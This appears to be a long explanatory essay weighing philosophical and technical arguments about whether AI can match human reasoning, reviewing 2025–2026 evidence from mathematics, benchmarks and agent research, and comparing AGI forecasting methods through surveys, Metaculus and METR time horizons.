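When someone hears that a meeting has moved to Thursday, she changes a few of her plans without considering whether the news affects her beliefs about Portugal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thinking requires solving this "frame problem", which in its general form takes an unmanageable amount of computation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes this as a claim only that human-level language may be intractable, because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. People sometimes forget that they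 also have a dentist appointment on Thursday, and a machine would only have to guess as well as they do to match their reasoning.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection (1980) is about understanding, and he can accept every premise of the argument from the brain. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he passes out the characters the book prescribes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and in his view a computer running a program does nothing more than he does.

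Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed a program that simulates each nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle accepted that such a program might be possible but said it wouldn't understand either, because it would copy the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. Chalmers disagrees, holding that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure will also duplicate the important inner aspects of having a mind.

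Searle stipulated that the Chinese room gives excellent answers, so the dispute over whether it understands them doesn't affect their quality. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone when he discusses the prospects for AI, which also lets him set aside Ned Block's objection about the look-up table. If a system without understanding designs a vaccine, the vaccine will still work. Someone forecasting when machines will be able to do a job can accept Searle's conclusion without changing the forecast. The dispute does matter a great deal to whether a machine deserves moral concern, or whether it means what it says.

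### A theorem about learning from data

The most technical objection concerns the premise about resources. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation, but claims to prove that producing human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is infeasible.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and an adequate program exists for her to find. Her program has to fit within some maximum length and must come from a class of programs that includes at least simple neural networks or something equivalent.

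She also needs very little to succeed. Call a situation *s*, the set of all possible behaviours *B*, and the human-like behaviours in that situation *B<sub>s</sub>*. Her method must have a non-negligible chance of finding a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the required improvement over chance. Here *n* is the length of a situation's description in binary digits, and "non-negligible" means that ε(*n*) shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, chance is 1%. With *n* = 100 and ε = 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a program that did something human-like 1.01%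 of the time would pass.

The theorem is that no tractable method can do even this. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. An exponential running time, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, grows much faster. At *n* = 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof relies on an earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. He considered data for which either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 he proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Somebody could run it several times on Hirahara's data, keep the best program and test it on fresh examples. If that program beat guessing, a perfect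 program must exist, and if it didn't, there probably isn't one. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which his result rules out, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They think current systems seem human-like only because people haven't tested them rigorously enough.

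Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires the learning method to cope with any examples that a computer could generate efficiently. Those could include the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Computer scientists have long known that no method can learn everything of that kind, but human behaviour is mostly not scrambled in this way.

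Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify more than a decade ago. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A hard general problem often has easy cases, and the proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Van Rooij and colleagues say the ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but possibly harder in another, by requiring success on data that has nothing to do with people.

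Repairing the proof would require describing the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. It would also require accounting for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for scrambled data. Nobody has shown whether human reasoning has a structure that some method can exploit. One could argue that human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include what people write on the paper.

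His reply seems decisive against the claim to have proved that the task is intractable, although, as he says, it doesn't prove that the task is tractable. (The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published his reply in 2026.)

In the later paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy uses the evolutionary argument against claims of this kind. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. The alternative, which Guerzhoy finds easier to believe, is that the standard assumptions about hard problems are false. But a critic could accept that Earth was lucky, since only lucky planets would have creatures able to discuss the question. The same objection weakens Chalmers's version of the argument.

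Even a repaired theorem would cover less than the paper suggests. It measures a machine's success by how closely it resembles people, so a machine that gave correct proofs where people make mistakes would score lower. Dr Ingenia also learns only from examples of behaviour. She could learn much more about the brain from a scan than from its behaviour, and her machine could use a proof-checking program to test whether a new proof is right, even if no human has written one like it.

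### Three kinds of possibility

A machine that matches human reasoning could be possible in principle, with resources people could obtain, or with today's methods. These claims are listed from weakest to strongest. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The table shows what would follow if each objection were correct.

| Objection | In principle | With attainable resources | By today's methods |
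|---|---|---|---|
| A non-physical mind affects behaviour | Perhaps impossible | Perhaps impossible | Probably impossible |
| Lucas and Penrose | Impossible for a computer, perhaps possible for another machine | Unknown | Impossible |
| Dreyfus | Possible for a machine that doesn't depend on explicit rules | Unknown | Doubtful for systems trained only on text |
| Fodor's frame problem | Possible | Perhaps impossible | Perhaps impossible |
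| Searle | Possible, without understanding | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Possible | Impossible by learning from examples of behaviour | Impossible, to the extent that they learn only from such examples |
| A brain copy needs molecular detail | Possible | Impossible by copying a brain | Unaffected |

Only the first two rows give a reason to doubt that a computer could match human reasoning in principle, and both reasons are weak. The dualist argument requires the mind to influence nerve cells in a way for which there is no good evidence, and Lucas's argument requires us to know that human reasoning is consistent. It is therefore very likely that a computer could match human reasoning in principle. The case that the necessary resources are attainable is good but less certain. The brain reasons using 20 watts and about a kilogram and a half of tissue, but this doesn't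 tell us how much searching it would take to find such a design.

None of this shows that today's methods will work. Guerzhoy finds that many well-known objections to language models come down to one claim, that a network could represent human-level language but can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Nobody has proved or refuted that claim, and for now the best evidence is what trained systems can and can't do.

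## How close current systems come to human reasoning

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, two of them philosophers, claim that today's large language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Their bar is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

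### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines the way they judge a new colleague. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she infers measles from a rash and a fever. After seeing a colleague succeed in enough varied ways, people conclude that he is intelligent because that best explains his success. They do this without looking inside his head to verify that he understands his work.

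Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's article for the university. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They think it unfair to demand a revolutionary discovery from a machine, since few people ever make one. Chen's conclusion is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

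The comment answers ten objections, including that the models have no goals of their own and act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues accept this, but reply that an oracle which answered every question accurately and never started a conversation would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds this reply much too hasty. On one plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting as things change. The oracle might then be intelligent but lack the general intelligence that is in dispute.

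Another objection is that the models lack bodies. The reply is that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story, in the same discussion, points out that this reply fits badly with the definition of AGI. If AGI means doing almost everything human minds do, including controlling a hand, the alien may be brilliant and still not qualify. So the reply works only if motor control doesn't count as a cognitive task, and people also disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

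The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but objects to relying on behaviour alone. He says that a good inference to the best explanation uses all the available evidence, including how something produced the behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not once she learns that the shop might also stock convincing fakes. Maudlin thinks that knowing an answer came from an unassisted human brain is relevant in the same way, and he doesn't think it is a bias to take this into account.

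Maudlin seems right about the principle, and it changes which successes count as strong evidence. Memory is an unlikely explanation when a student solves an olympiad problem under supervision, but it is much more plausible for a model trained on most of the internet, including discussions of similar problems. A correct proof of something nobody had proved before is better evidence, because there was no existing proof to memorize. But Maudlin also said that no quality of output could by itself persuade him that a machine is intelligent, citing Ned Block's example of a giant look-up table. The table shows that output can't *guarantee* intelligence. Inference to the best explanation never provides a guarantee, so his principle doesn't justify refusing to be persuaded by output alone.

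In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) offers a rival explanation based on how language models work. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next fragment of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence. However, "it predicts the next fragment" explains very little. To predict the next line of a correct new proof, a network has to compute something that tracks whether the line follows, and we can't tell from the training objective what that is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the description accurate at the level of mechanism but misleading as a complete account. A mathematician would also still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every step between a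 question and the mathematician's answer, but Vannacci's standard implies otherwise.

There is some direct evidence that models reach human-like answers by a different process from people. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement or lower their confidence, while the models tended to give firm verdicts, even if the uncertainty was explicit in the material. This counts against the claim that the models' process is indistinguishable from a human's, and somewhat against the claim that they reason at a human level, since knowing when to withhold judgement is part of reasoning well.

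The blog post *Turing cycles* complains that human-level intelligence is a mix of intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Assessing each ability separately is more informative than arguing about intelligence as a whole.

### Mathematics

Machines have advanced most in mathematics since Chen and colleagues wrote. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between the two dates, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42%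 of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

A proof requires more than a right answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof for a question open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for showing whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms. Its core shrinks as it spins ever faster, until the equations break down after a finite time.

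The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the system ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. A person writing a thousand words a day would need more than 250,000 years to write that much. OpenAI had set the system on all six unsolved Millennium problems without expecting it to solve any, and says it solved one, Navier-Stokes.

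It is unclear how much the system relied on people's work. OpenAI began the attempt after rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and researchers can get an idea of where to look even from a false rumour. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but it accepts that records of the two men's sessions with its tools, stripped of identifying details, may have made its models better.

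OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published what it judged significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, so the model doesn't always need 10,000 agents. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI left some results out. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would make it much easier to judge how capable the model is.

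Many of these results still lack a complete check. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says it found the problems itself, while other reports credit outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are a small fraction of the 722, but they reflect only the errors found so far.

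In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the problem list hadn't read (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The episode is a good reason to ask who has checked a claim, and the checks on the most famous result of 2026 are reassuring.

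On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so they also confirmed that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims a weaker result, that the function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The full hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument is wrong.

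In a second paper released that day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released.

Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof together. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says that Claude then "far outpaced me", and that his own summary of its part "might make zero sense". The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can contribute ideas beyond those of an expert in the field, though only weak evidence about what a model would do alone.

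Judged by their finished mathematics, machines now at least match capable humans on problems that defeated generations of mathematicians, but they do worse at explaining. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI garbage, although another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Terence Tao holds that a complete proof needs a proper explanation, and by that standard some of this work is unfinished.

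### Unfamiliar games

Models can draw on a huge literature in research mathematics. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tries to remove this advantage. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes, and then win. People can solve all of the games. In the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored 0.50%. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

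GPT-6 Astra then received two very different scores on the same day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. It also determines what the model can still see after hundreds of moves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game the harness has to drop or summarize some of it. If the early moves are dropped, the model may lose a rule it discovered there, but a good summary lets it carry on. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing this material.

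The gap of 37 percentage points therefore came from the software, not from any change in the network. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing models. Someone who wants to know what a machine can do has reason to prefer 99.9%, just as a fair test of an accountant would let her take notes. But a person normally decides for herself what to write down, whereas OpenAI's engineers designed part of the method here. It would help to know whether the same features work equally well in a setting nobody had prepared for. OpenAI says Astra saturates the benchmark, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

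### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), seemed to show that reasoning models fail beyond a certain level of difficulty. It tested the models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and giving them the solution method didn't help much.

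Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He argued that the longest solutions hit the limit on how much a model could write, and that models could handle 15 discs when he asked for a program that would print the moves. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed in the original paper had no solution. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when given only solvable ones, but they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in short stages.

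Later systems got past this limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc tower into single moves and had several copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though the researchers arguably did the planning. By OpenAI's account, nobody did the planning for the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result, and their argument was far longer than any puzzle in the Apple paper. The Apple team had shown that models of early 2025 were unreliable at long mechanical procedures. That was a real weakness but not a ceiling on reasoning, and most people would also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves.

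Other tests have led to similar disputes. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, an earlier Apple test that varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. It warns against concluding that models have or lack "genuine reasoning" without rigorous statistical analysis.

### Where the systems still fall short

Most work is less clearly defined than proving a theorem. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

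Two cases are a very small sample, the judges may have favoured their own way of answering the question, and stronger models have appeared since. But the agents could build and run the experiments, so the problem presumably lay in deciding which experiments were worth running and what their results meant. A mathematician who poses a precise conjecture has already made many of those decisions.

OpenAI's own measurements also show that agents still depend on people. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The figure leaves out the tasks that failed. (Researchers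 also track the length of task that a model can complete, and many forecasts extrapolate from that measure.)

The systems are also poor at learning on the job. A new employee rarely makes the mistakes of her first week by her second year, but the numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but it carries over from each session only what it wrote down.

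Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models need vastly more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess played today, but an employer whose software changed last month needs someone who can still learn quickly. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy offers a reply that suits their purposes better. He compares the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories, and doesn't think that such deficits rule out general intelligence. He has a point about intelligence, but the deficit is large by the standard of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, since so many of those tasks involve remembering what happened last week.

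ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, because the player has to learn each game while playing it, but the games are much shorter than a job. Yarrow Bouchard proposed a three-month trial as a remote employee, which would test far more.

Finally, current systems' abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict from human experience. A reader of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. A child who can name the parts of a dog would have no trouble labeling the drawing. Another reader, who works on computer vision, replied that developers had probably added the visual components to the language model as an afterthought.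 This reader expected the fault to disappear within one to three years.

The example comes from early 2026 and may already be out of date. Unevenness matters even if each fault disappears, because it makes success on one task a poor guide to performance on others. If a human professor writes an excellent proof, people can safely assume that she can also label a possum. Another participant at Daily Nous adds that the professor could say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her warnings would probably match her mistakes. The news-source experiment suggests that models do this badly.

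### Whether the gaps are basic

Chen and colleagues could accept every weakness on this list and still call the systems intelligent. For predicting when machines will reach human-level reasoning, it matters more whether further training of the same kind will remove the weaknesses. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The respondents know the field, but their judgement is hard to apply now. They answered when reasoning models were only months old, and "current approaches" may not include the training methods and harnesses that produced the results of 2026. Respondents could also have expected AGI soon by some other route.

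Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, in a 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy. One of his arguments, from lectures in 2023, is mathematical. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of being a mistake that takes the answer off course for good, and that mistakes are independent. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still right at the end is

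P = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model makes one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, the chance that a 10,000-token answer contains none is about 1 in 22,000. The formula is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and the proof checker Lean rejects a bad step before anything depends on it. If mistakes were permanent, no system could write 130 billion tokens and end with a valid proof.

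This does not affect LeCun's other main argument. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model to predict what its actions will do. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, which language models can often do. But saying that a glass will break if it falls is much easier than catching it. Robots would be a better test of this dispute than results in pure mathematics, which are irrelevant to it.

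Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro that current models are increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence, but become unreliable when conditions differ even modestly from those they were trained on. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores can't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence if the benchmarks don't test for them.

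Part of this case is now weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the mathematical results of the time because they concerned isolated Erdős problems, some of which had stayed open because they were obscure, and because the models mostly recombined known techniques. The objection about obscurity doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous. Their objection that the models rely on people to set tasks and correct the results has held up much better, given what Kirgis and colleagues found, though several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

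People who expect continued training to close the gaps can point to ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, not counting OpenAI's special features. Chen and colleagues object to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond what machines can now do. Sceptics could avoid this charge by naming in advance a task that they expect the next few models to fail.

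The record is less encouraging than it looks, however, because the gaps that closed fastest were on tasks that computers can score automatically. A computer can mark a FrontierMath answer, check a proof in Lean, or detect whether a player has won a game, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reinforce whatever works. No program can reliably determine whether a research question was worth asking, and nobody can run a year of employment a million times. If developers find a good substitute for automatic scoring, perhaps by having models judge one another, the remaining gaps may close as quickly as the others did. If they don't, machines might prove theorems that no human can prove but still need a supervisor for an ordinary week of research.

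Learning on the job is probably the hardest case. Better notes and occasional retraining may be enough, in which case the problem is mostly engineering. Or a system may have to keep changing its own network as it works. Developers have tried for decades to do this without the network losing what it had already learned. Keeping an agent with excellent notes on one project for a year could help show which is true. If it still needed the same corrections as in its first week, LeCun and Marcus would have a much better argument than they can now make from any benchmark.

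## Forecasts of when it might happen and how they are made

Nobody can predict from today's systems when the remaining gaps will close, because nobody knows how long the unsolved problems will take to solve. Forecasters instead survey experts, pool the guesses of volunteers on public websites, extend measured trends, or model what happens when AI speeds up AI research. As of November 2026, these methods give dates from 2027 to about 2050. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they are forecasting different milestones.

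### Surveys and expert panels

The combined forecast from the latest AI Impacts survey is an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. AI Impacts asks some respondents by what year HLMI will have a given chance of existing, and asks others how likely it is to exist within a given number of years. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

Such an average can hide disagreement among respondents. If one researcher were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and another were certain it would arrive in 2070, their averaged curve would stay at 50% between those years, though neither would expect it to arrive then. So a 50% date of 2042 doesn't mean that a typical respondent expects HLMI in about 2042.

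The weakest assumption is that people who build AI have a reasonably stable view of when it will reach the milestone. The 56-year gap between the survey's dates for tasks and for occupations suggests that many don't. The answers are also old. AI Impacts published them in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The respondents hadn't seen any of the mathematical results of 2026, and we can only guess how much those results would have changed their answers.

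In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it will, the experts' median date for its arrival is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

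These dates leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

That gives only a 40% chance by 2050, so the date with even odds is later. The calculation is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The bar is also very high, because AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the question asks whether most of the panel will agree that it exists. A single occupation that AI had not mastered could delay the milestone until many years after AI had taken over most office work.

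### Public forecasting platforms

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the entries and gives recent ones more weight. On 26 July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

To count as weakly general in the easier question, a system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question's criteria include a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Part of the four-year gap between the two forecast dates therefore probably reflects how long forecasters expect robots to take to become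 that dexterous.

Precise criteria prevent arguments about whether AGI has arrived, but the chosen tests may no longer matter by the time a system can pass them. Metaculus users wrote these questions in the early 2020s. Today's models can do mathematics far harder than the exam requires, but few developers have much reason to train one to play an old video game. Forecasters therefore also have to guess whether anyone will run the tests.

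Forecasters on such a site can respond to news within hours, an advantage over a survey that takes nearly two years to appear. However, they learn slowly from their mistakes on a question like this, because someone who predicts 2032 today may wait six years to find out how wrong the prediction was.

### Time horizons

Forecasts can also be based on measured trends, without asking people for dates. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can show the trend from 2019 models to 2026 models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by measuring tasks from several benchmarks by how long each takes a skilled person. The shortest tasks take a few seconds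 and the longest about eight hours.

METR then records which tasks each model completes and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 completes half of the 16-hour tasks, 80% of the 4-hour tasks and 94% of the one-hour tasks. The hours are how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

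The first study covered 170 tasks and 13 models. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took a person 59 minutes. This task length, called the 50% horizon, had doubled about every seven months. METR projected that it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

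According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures of January 2026, the horizon now grows about tenfold per year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what works. They can't keep increasing that share so fast once it is large.

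The choice of doubling time has a big effect on the date. If the horizon is *h*<sub>0</sub> today and doubles every *d* months, the number of months until it reaches *H* is

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*h*<sub>0</sub>).

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Starting from there gives these dates:

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
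|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.4 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

Each doubling adds three months to the disagreement, for a total of 16 months for the first target and 27 for the second. The choice of target also matters. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required for automated programming from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

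No known horizon corresponds to human-level reasoning, and this is a more serious weakness than the uncertain doubling time. A person who has worked at a company for ten years isn't doing one very long task. Second Thoughts argues that many readers misread METR's first study as predicting AGI within five years, when it said little about AGI. METR also considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so for the strongest models the trend is becoming a projection from older measurements.

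### Evidence from real work

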